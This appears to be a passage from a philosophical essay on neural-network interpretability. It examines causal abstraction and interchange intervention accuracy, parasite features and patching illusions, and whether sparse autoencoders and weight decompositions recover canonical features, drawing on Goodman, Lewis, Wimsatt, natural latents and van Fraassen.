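Sutter and colleagues compared three types of map. The simplest matches each variable to a group of neurons. A linear map rotates the activations first. A non-linear map is itself a neural network, designed to run backwards as well as forwards.

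One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For an algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately, IIA with linear maps fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The drop with linear maps would suggest that the results of the comparisons were no longer easy to find in the third layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

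Not every algorithm fitted in practice. An algorithm that copies the first vector and then does everything else in one step stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear map was too small to find the match.

They also studied the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary" in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. These random models can't choose the right name, so the map must have supplied the solution. They fail the theorem's last condition, but they can still reach 100% because IIA counts only the answers that follow a swap, and the map can send swapped states to ones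 that produce the algorithm's answer.

The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only once training was complete, and its score followed the model's accuracy more closely than the other maps' scores did.

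This change looks like a fact about the network, because the algorithm and the types of map were the same at every stage and only the weights changed. So the weights must explain why a simple map succeeded at the end but not at the start. A realist can say that training built the variable into the model in a form that later layers could use, so the map had less to add.

Training does not always make a match easier. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned the task, and they fitted the algorithm less well than their random versions did. Sutter and colleagues also tested only one algorithm on this task. Showing that the model uses this algorithm rather than a rival would require evidence that the rival needs a more complex map.

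### Grue and natural properties

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction. Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. Yet if we expect the emeralds that nobody examines before that date to be grue, we expect them to be blue. Our evidence fits both words equally well, so we need some other reason to prefer "green".

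The map in the adding example resembles "grue". It handles hidden states from ordinary inputs one way and the mixed states in whatever way produces the right answers. It matches the rival map on every ordinary input, just as "grue" matches "green" on every emerald observed so far.

Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many earlier predictions. If this is also why researchers prefer linear maps, the preference depends on their habits, though those habits have a good record. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people use. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and one property is less natural than another if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is longer. Sider's idea that some terms are "structural" extends this approach. A Lewisian would say that "green"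 is better than "grue" because it matches a more natural division, and could hope to say the same about some maps.

Lewis expected to find the perfectly natural properties in physics, which is little help in deciding how to divide up activations. But we can adapt his idea by building definitions from the network's own operations. The next layer usually begins by multiplying activations by a matrix, so it can extract a variable that is a weighted sum of them in one step. The network might need many layers to extract what an eight-layer map extracts. So we have a reason to prefer linear maps that is based on the network rather than on researchers' habits, and this reduces the problem that simplicity depends on the language of description.

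It doesn't justify banning non-linear maps, though. Networks apply non-linear functions too, so two layers can use information that one matrix can't extract. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form. We may miss mechanisms like these if we allow only linear maps, but if we allow all maps, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They are inclined to take the results for the largest Pythia model as support for linear representation, but they say they can't justify this formally.

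The number of operations the network would need to read a variable is a matter of fact. The network's depth sets an upper limit on how many are acceptable, but the exact cutoff is at least partly a convention.

We can also catch some grue-like maps by testing them on new cases now, which nobody can do with future emeralds. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that someone could learn it from some examples and apply it to others.

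### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In English, the subject's number determines whether the verb is "is" or "are", and its gender makes no difference. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, but a linear map can make it look as if gender controls the verb.

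Let g be the value of the new neuron, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the activity along a direction that controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". A linear map can re-describe this pair of numbers as

v = g
k = n − 1.5g

For "The man next to the counter", suppose g = −1 and n = −1, so v = −1 and k = 0.5. We swap in v = 1 from a sentence about a woman and leave k alone. Since n = k + 1.5v, n becomes 2, and the model continues with "are". The verb changes only because the map keeps k fixed, which forces n to change. Changing g alone would not affect the verb, yet the swap makes v look like a gender variable that controls it.

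A parasite feature is an apparent variable that a map creates by using activity along one direction, which separates the inputs, to shift activations along another, causally independent direction, which steers the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps can do this under three conditions. First, one direction must separate the inputs into two classes. Second, another direction must reliably steer the output once activity along it passes a threshold. Third, the classes must be far enough apart, and each bunched tightly enough, that a single amount of amplification changes the output when two inputs differ in class but not when they share one. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

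The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. Swapping a sentence's own values into itself changes nothing, whatever map we use, so a normal English model will still write "is" after a singular female subject. The gender example therefore shows how a swap can produce a misleading effect, but it can't be a perfect causal abstraction.

This also occurs in real models. Sutter and colleagues used maps slightly more flexible than rotations that could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions. In Pythia-1B, they found a direction that made the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Another map made a review's topic, food or entertainment, seem to control whether Llama 3.1 8B called the review positive or negative. On words the map had not seen in training, swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times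 more probable relative to the other label. Testing a map on new words is therefore not always enough to expose a false variable.

An addition example is more worrying because a researcher might have believed the result. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a network does the same, replacing its carry value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but searches using the more flexible maps seemed to find one.

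Further tests suggested that this map was parasitic too. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They could also use the presence or absence of a carry to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, so the effect was not specific to 10. In a genuine case, where a singular or plural subject determines the form of the verb, the direction that separated the inputs also steered the output. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that steered the output.

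The ablation is not conclusive, because other components sometimes compensate for missing ones, and the model might store the carry in a non-linear form. Still, researchers exposed the false variable by testing the network itself, which supports the realist view that some explanations with high IIA are wrong rather than equally good alternatives. A conventionalist can ask who decides that two directions are causally independent. Sutter and colleagues admit that this is hard to define and rely partly on what a competent model should treat as unrelated. But researchers can measure whether moving along one direction changes the effect of the other.

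### Was the patching explanation false?

Researchers had already disagreed about a closely related case. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that patching along a direction can activate a "dormant parallel pathway" that makes a model behave as if a feature had changed. They called this an interpretability illusion but didn't think it made this type of patching useless.

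Their toy network copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The second neuron is normally 0, so the output comes entirely from the third. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, we add 2 to each of them, and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x had been 5, although the third neuron hasn't changed.

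In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and regarded such results as discoveries about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues had tested for illusions by removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checking whether patching still worked. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third neuron, which everyone agreed genuinely carried x. Patching along the remaining part of its direction gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject a correct explanation.

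This result depends on the length of the remaining part. If we rescale it to length one, as patching normally requires, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the failure worse, but the arithmetic does not support this. The disputed direction also passes after rescaling, so this toy network can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from illusory ones.

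Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. On the name task, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the layers of neurons had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at most 4.2%, while the model itself was right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues took this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

In the toy network, patching along the direction controls the output, so the disputed explanation is adequate for that kind of control. But it is wrong to claim that the network normally uses the first two neurons to copy x, because the output is still x for every input when we set both to zero. Someone who believed this claim would wrongly predict the result of that ablation. A pragmatist who cares about more than one kind of intervention therefore also has a reason to reject the explanation.

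Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Likewise, what researchers can identify in a network depends on the interventions they use. But the difference between a working pathway and a dormant one exists before anyone intervenes, just as one filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

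### Causal abstraction as an account of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation. They think a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, so it should show what would happen if things were different. Causal abstraction requires corresponding changes to the system and the algorithm to have corresponding effects, which rules out Putnam's mapping of the rock.

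Their account still leaves open which maps to allow, and they use two small circuits to show how much can depend on this choice. Both circuits take two pairs of inputs and output 1 if comparing each pair gives the same result. The first circuit has a variable for each comparison, B₁ and B₂, and calculates the output from them. The second has a variable D₁ for the first comparison, but it calculates the final answer D₂ from all four inputs and copies D₂ to the output. A one-to-one map turns the second circuit into the first by setting B₁ = D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

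Changing D₁ alone never affects the second circuit's output, but changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed always affects the first's. Suppose D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. To change B₁ to 0 without changing B₂, we have to set D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1. The output changes because we changed D₂, just as the verb changed in the gender example because the map kept k fixed. The second circuit implements the first if we count this double change as a single intervention, but not if we may set only one of the second circuit's variables at a time.

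Geiger and colleagues also define a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of variables in the system. This excludes the map between the two circuits, because B₂ depends on both D₁ and D₂. Some networks do satisfy it. In one example, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they are not, so the pair encodes whether the inputs are equal. But if a network spreads its variables across overlapping groups of neurons, we can't identify them using the stricter relation, and we again have to decide which re-descriptions to allow.

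The best defence of causal abstraction is that the theorem about unrestricted maps is no more damaging than the fact that some curve passes through any set of points. Curve-fitting is still useful because a curve that fits old points may fail on new ones. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. A realist can add that a variable the network really uses should help us predict how the network responds to new inputs and to kinds of intervention not used to find the map.

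The map for the random language models was trained on one set of names and could not be relied on for others. The carry variable passed swaps on new sums, but those swaps did not show that the model could add almost as well without it. Someone who accepts causal abstraction can therefore reject both explanations without changing the definition of implementation. They must still decide how many kinds of intervention an explanation has to predict, and requiring more kinds will leave fewer algorithms that any network implements exactly.

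## Whether features are natural units of a network

Researchers who test whether a network carries out an algorithm must first decide which variables to look for. Many hope to avoid this choice by extracting a list of features from the network's activations. If only one list is correct, explanations that use it have a strong claim to be privileged. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most popular tool, do not find such a list. But they also often fail on artificial data for which a correct list exists, so their failure is only weak evidence that real networks have none.

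### One list of atomic features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units "canonical" if it is complete, atomic and unique. A list of features for one layer of a network is complete if it contains every feature the network represents in that layer, and atomic if none of its features breaks down into simpler ones. It is unique if no other list is both complete and atomic, ignoring differences in order and scale. The realist hypothesis for that layer is that a canonical list exists.

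The completeness of a feature list matters for safety. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. An incomplete list could not show this, because a missing feature might be involved in lying.

The items in an SAE's dictionary are candidates for the list. Each item has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations h. The SAE's encoder sets the items' strengths f, and its decoder adds up the directions in proportion to these strengths to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

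|h − ĥ|² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S(f) grows with the number or strength of the active items. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the weight λ of the sparsity penalty. In a variant called TopK, they choose a number k instead of λ, and the encoder keeps only the k strongest items. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed. A realist can accept that poor settings give poor results, but hopes that all reasonable settings lead to the same list.

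### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues use an example to show how an SAE's settings can change what it learns. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, and a network represents each of these six attributes as a separate direction. For a blue square, it adds the "blue" direction to the "square" direction. An SAE with six items can learn the six attributes, while an SAE with nine can learn the nine combinations, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the combinations are sparser because each input needs only one item instead of two.

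| | Six attributes | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Active items per input | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to name them, if any pair of attributes might occur | log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 |
| Bits to name them, if the code knows that one colour and one shape always occur | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 |

There are 15 ways to choose two items out of six, but six of these pairs never occur because they contain two colours or two shapes. A code that ignores this wastes bits on impossible inputs. Describing an input as a combination therefore takes fewer bits than listing its two items in that code, and the same number as listing them in a code that excludes the impossible pairs.

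We could also count the bits needed to write down the dictionary. If each direction consists of 768 16-bit numbers, the three additional directions take up 36,864 bits. With the wasteful code, combinations save 0.74 bits per input, so they shorten the total description after about 50,000 inputs. With the better code, they never shorten it.

A common penalty in SAE training adds up the strengths of the active items, which differs from both of these ways of counting bits. If the six attribute directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, "blue" and "square" each have a strength of 1, for a total of 2. The direction for "blue square" must also have length 1, so its strength is √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours combinations, even though we stipulated that the network represents six attributes. In this example there is a fact about which features the network has,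 and an SAE with nine items can recover the wrong ones.

The two dictionaries also differ on new cases. If the training data contain no blue squares, the six attributes can still describe one, but the dictionary of combinations has no item for it. Anyone who cares about generalisation therefore has a reason to prefer the attributes, but the SAE's training objective does not reward this kind of generalisation.

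### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs are complete by "stitching" them, which means adding items from a larger SAE to a smaller one. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 items. If adding an item improves the reconstruction, the item carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the reconstruction gets worse, the two SAEs overlap, and the combined reconstruction includes the same information twice.

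Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this item was active than on other inputs. For the SAE that contained the item, the difference was 0.29. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but a realist could accept this and recommend larger ones.

But larger SAEs seem to contain items that are combinations of others. Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 items and trained a second one, a "meta-SAE", to rebuild the directions of those items from a dictionary of only 2,304. The meta-SAE used about four items for each direction. For example, it broke down the item for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language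 model picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

This is weaker evidence than the stitching result. The meta-SAE's breakdowns accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. We can also write any direction as a sum of others, and such a sum reveals the network's own features only if the network uses the parts separately. But the result fits what we would expect from the colour example.

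If small SAEs miss features and large ones combine them, there may be no size that gives a list that is both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

### Starting again from a different seed

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness more directly. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the items of the two SAEs so that the directions in each pair were as similar as possible. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine of the angle between its directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

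Only 42% of the 32,768 dictionary items had a match. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the items in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 items, trained on the much larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller portion of their items, and longer training increased the overlap.

Latents in one SAE that had no match in the other were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar latent in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never learn that a latent for these country names was possible.

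The results depend on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to changes of seed. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for SAEs that penalise the sum of strengths than for TopK SAEs. They conclude that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the variation to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). This is compatible with realism, because one of these solutions could be the right one.

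In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 items each, and calculated how often each item in one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Most items reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

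Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable items and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable items are active less often. Removing the stable items still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more. Automatic descriptions of unstable items used the word "substring" in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. So the items that vary between runs tend to be about fragments of text, and the model depends on each of them relatively little.

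The directions of the unstable items also occupy a similar region of the space of possible activations in each run. The SAEs divide that region up differently, much as two people can choose different pairs of axes for the same plane. On this interpretation, the region is a fact about the network, but the choice of directions within it is close to a convention. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so some overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence of a similarity across runs when they trained a classifier to recognise unstable items in one run and it did almost as well on others.

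Even if only the region is reproducible, the network might still have one correct set of features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from known features in a low-dimensional region. Their SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features, even though a correct set existed.

### Scores that random directions can match

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They made the task easier for the SAEs by matching these numbers, setting the dictionary size to 3,200 and the number of active items to 20.

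When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in language models, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three each recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and a small change in method can determine whether it finds them.

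Real models have no known correct features to check against, so researchers judge SAEs by other scores. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one version, each dictionary item's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction.

| Score | Versions with random parts | Ordinary SAEs |
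|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the items | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This undermines the inference from "this item makes sense to us" to "the network uses this feature", although it does not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of items, there are many chances for an SAE's activity to match something people recognise, even if its directions are nearly random.

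Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers need to decide what a dictionary is for before they score it. They propose that its items should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" for explaining a model's behaviour. They derive five criteria:

- No two items represent the same concept.
- The items cover all the concepts.
- No item mixes unrelated concepts.
- Every item is active on some inputs.
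- Only a few items are active on each input.

In an evaluation of hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a typical SAE's ten most frequently active latents made up 7.8% of the total activity on an input. In some SAEs the figure was over 30%. The latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. A simple average over all latents hides this problem because it gives a latent that matters constantly the same weight as one that rarely matters.

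Under the criteria, whether a dictionary's items are "atomic" depends on which concepts we choose. Suppose a dictionary has one item for each of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. It fails if our concepts are the individual colours and shapes, because each item mixes two of them, but it passes if our concepts are the combinations themselves, such as "blue square". Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their evidence depends on how finely one divides the concepts. Their framework can show that a dictionary is bad for a given purpose, but a realist needs something in the network that determines which concepts to use.

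### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) offer the most constructive reply in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They divide up the weights that compute the activations, rather than the activations themselves. Each piece is a matrix that reads one direction in the activations and writes another. For each input, a second network estimates which pieces are necessary.

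A good decomposition has to meet four criteria. The pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be simple. The fourth and most distinctive criterion is that the pieces unnecessary on an input can be switched off fully or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. During training, the method tries random combinations and also searches for those that change the output most.

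This criterion is meant to prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad item with several narrow ones. Suppose a network multiplies a signal x by a weight of 1 whenever the text mentions an animal. Someone proposes splitting this weight into a lion piece and a tiger piece, each with a weight of 1, and a third piece with a weight of −1 that makes the total correct. If we use only the lion piece for lions and only the tiger piece for tigers, every output is right. But the tiger piece is supposedly unnecessary for lions, so leaving it on should make no difference. When we leave both on and switch off the third piece, the output is 2x, so the proposal fails.

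The criterion also gives an answer in the colour example. A piece reads activations by multiplying them by fixed numbers and adding up the results. Since the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction,

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

A piece that gives zero for the three inputs on the right must also give zero for a blue square, so any piece that responds to blue squares also responds to at least one of the others. If the piece is not needed for that other input, switching it on there will usually change the output. An SAE avoids this problem because its encoder can use a threshold that only the combination of blue and square exceeds. If the network itself had a neuron with such a threshold, a piece that read from that neuron could respond only to blue squares. The choice between attributes and combinations would then depend on how the network computes, as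 a realist wants.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. When they varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used more items almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. The method's stable count is good evidence that it does not split features simply because it has room to do so.

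A second test is less convincing. For 57% of the items in a small transcoder, a larger one contained more than one match, which suggests splitting. The figure for the weight pieces was only 2.7%. But two pieces counted as a match only if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, and pieces from separate runs were rarely that similar. A method can therefore score well on this test because its pieces have no matches.

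The pieces are unstable across different seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar piece from another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Directions the pieces write | 0.48 |
| Directions the pieces read | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 |
| Whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 and 0.44 |
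| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 and 0.81 |

Training makes the features found with different seeds much more alike than chance would, but not nearly alike enough to count as the same set. The transcoders that agreed best across seeds came from methods that also split features, so these methods show one of the two signs of a correct decomposition (agreement across seeds) but not the other (features that don't split).

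Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network's weights must have a single correct decomposition. Networks may learn easily because many solutions work well, and there may similarly be many equally faithful ways to divide up the weights. They would value faithfulness more than agreement between runs.

Their decomposition does not yet fully meet their own standard of faithfulness. With only the necessary pieces active, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces changed the output moderately, but a search 16 times as long changed it drastically. They do not want complete robustness, because that could rule out short explanations that are almost right. They suggest asking which changes people are likely to make in practice, so part of the criterion depends on human purposes.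 The remaining variation between seeds could therefore still reflect either several correct decompositions or several incorrect ones.

### Features and holism about meaning

So far we have treated each feature as having its content independently of the others. Holists about meaning, by contrast, think a word means what it does partly because of its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together.

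In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether SAEs provide an argument against holism. If the model builds "king" out of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", the word's meaning might come from these features rather than from its closeness to "queen" and "prince".

Grindrod answers that rebuilding a pattern from parts does not show that the parts are units of meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten strips. We could rebuild many words using strips from others, but we would learn about the printing from the strips, not about what the words mean.

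The features do not look much like basic meanings either. Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where only four features of an SAE were noticeably active. One responded to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words that predict "me" or "myself", and the fourth to verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" already covers most of the word's meaning, so the four features hardly break that meaning down. A random sample from another SAE included features for salt, roofs and air conditioning systems.

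Grindrod also describes feature absorption. An SAE might have an item for women's names and another for "Lily". Because training penalizes the SAE for activating more items, the first item may come to respond to women's names except "Lily". What an item responds to then depends on which other items are in the dictionary. This is a problem for the hypothesis of a canonical list, because adding a missing item can change what the others respond to.

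Grindrod concludes that features can join words in a network of similarity relations, so holism survives as long as we can count the features. That condition may not hold, because features are directions, and between any two directions there is another. He replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right about meanings, but a language model might still use intermediate directions that match no human concept. An SAE always gives a countable list because researchers choose its size, so its output cannot show that the model's own features are countable.

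Two models could have different axes and dictionaries but the same pattern of similarities. A realist who accepts holism could also argue that the objective fact is this pattern rather than any list of features.

### Agreement between models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that different neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve. To compare a language model with an image model, they gave the language model a set of captions and the image model the matching pictures, then checked whether the items closest to each other in one model were also closest in the other. Better language models agreed more with image models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

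Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the representations of different text models without any matching examples, which would be hard if the models organised texts in unrelated ways. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures tend to give larger networks higher scores even when their representations don't really agree. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree about which items were neighbours. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, the study of networks with different training histories, also found that representations can stay different after behaviour becomes similar.

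Even if two networks had exactly the same similarities between inputs, this would not give us a list of features. In the colour example, a blue square is equally close to a blue circle and a red square, and further from a red circle. All these distances could be the same in two networks, and researchers could still describe both networks with either six attributes or nine combinations.

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that we have good reason to believe in things that we can detect in several independent ways. We can both see and touch a table, for example, and both senses are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are not independent. Wimsatt discussed several mathematical models in biology that all seemed to show that natural selection between groups of organisms has little effect. The models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured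 this conclusion, so their agreement added little support.

Neural networks also have much in common. Most language models are transformers, learn to predict the next token and train on overlapping text from the internet. If that text contains millions of cookie notices, every model may learn a feature for them, but the feature's presence in all of them would not show that cookie notices are a basic category of reality.

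This is a strong objection to the claim that models learn the natural divisions of the world, but a weaker one to the claim that a feature belongs to a particular network. Even if shared training data caused every model to use a feature for cookie notices, each model still uses one.

A shared method of analysis is more worrying because it can produce agreement about features that no network uses. The 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had the same design, data and training objective. An item may appear in all of them because the network uses it or because SAEs of this type tend to find it. For example, the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues mostly recovered common features, so several runs could agree on those and miss the rest. The evidence for a feature would be stronger if two methods with different weaknesses, such as an SAE and a decomposition of the weights, both found it, especially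 if neither found it in a network with random weights.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, have tried to show when different minds or models must arrive at the same concepts. They consider two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ that a model uses to explain them. In the simplest version of their theory, Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

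1. **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
2. **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same object. Both clearly show its colour and shape, but they are otherwise unrelated. Colour alone meets the redundancy condition but not the mediation condition, because the photographs still have the object's shape in common. Colour, shape and the lighting in the first photograph together meet mediation but not redundancy, because the second photograph doesn't show that lighting. Colour and shape together meet both conditions.

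Suppose a second model explains the same photographs with a different variable, M, which meets the mediation condition. Then M must determine Λ. Once we know M, the photographs are independent of each other, so anything we work out from one is independent of anything we work out from the other. But we get the same Λ from both, so Λ must be independent of itself, which is possible only if M fixes its value. If M is also a natural latent, the same argument shows that Λ determines M, so the two variables contain the same information.

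Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of the result for conditions that hold only approximately. The result is a stronger reason to expect agreement than the observed similarity of existing models, because it doesn't depend on the models' architecture. But it assumes that both models make the same predictions about the same observations, and many variables that people care about may not meet the conditions.

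The result also depends on how we divide up what we observe. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches from the middle of the object's surface instead of whole photographs, each shows the object's colour but not its shape, so colour is a natural latent and shape isn't part of it. Whether a latent is natural is therefore relative to a choice of observations, whereas David Lewis's natural properties don't depend on such a choice.

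The theorem also leaves open how information divides into features, which a realist might hope it would settle. For the two photographs, one model could store the object's colour and shape separately, while another could store a single number from 1 to 9 for the combination. Each model can calculate the other's variable exactly, so both variables are natural latents. The theorem guarantees that the models have the same information about the object, but it doesn't determine whether that information consists of six features (three colours and three shapes) or nine.

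## What is chosen by purpose or convention, and what is not

In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, a latent is natural only relative to a choice of observations. Interpretability researchers make many similar choices before they get any result, such as which behaviour to explain, which sentences to test, and what to put in place of a component's output when they remove it. These choices don't by themselves make the resulting explanations conventional, because choosing a question is different from choosing its answer. People also often have good reasons to ask one question rather than another.

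### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the same words can express several why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean "Why the apple rather than some other fruit?" or "Why did he eat it rather than give it back to Eve?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the second question.

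Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question Q by three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact someone wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which specifies what sort of reason the person wants, such as a preceding cause or a motive. "P rather than the rest of X, because A" is a true answer if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A bears the relation R to P and X.

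For GPT-2 small, the topic might be that the network gave "Mary" the highest score. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the scores of both names, and another adds 2 only to the score of "Mary".

| What we compare | Effect of the head that raises both names | Effect of the head that raises "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" with "John" | 0 | 2 |
| "Mary" with "the" | 3 | 2 |

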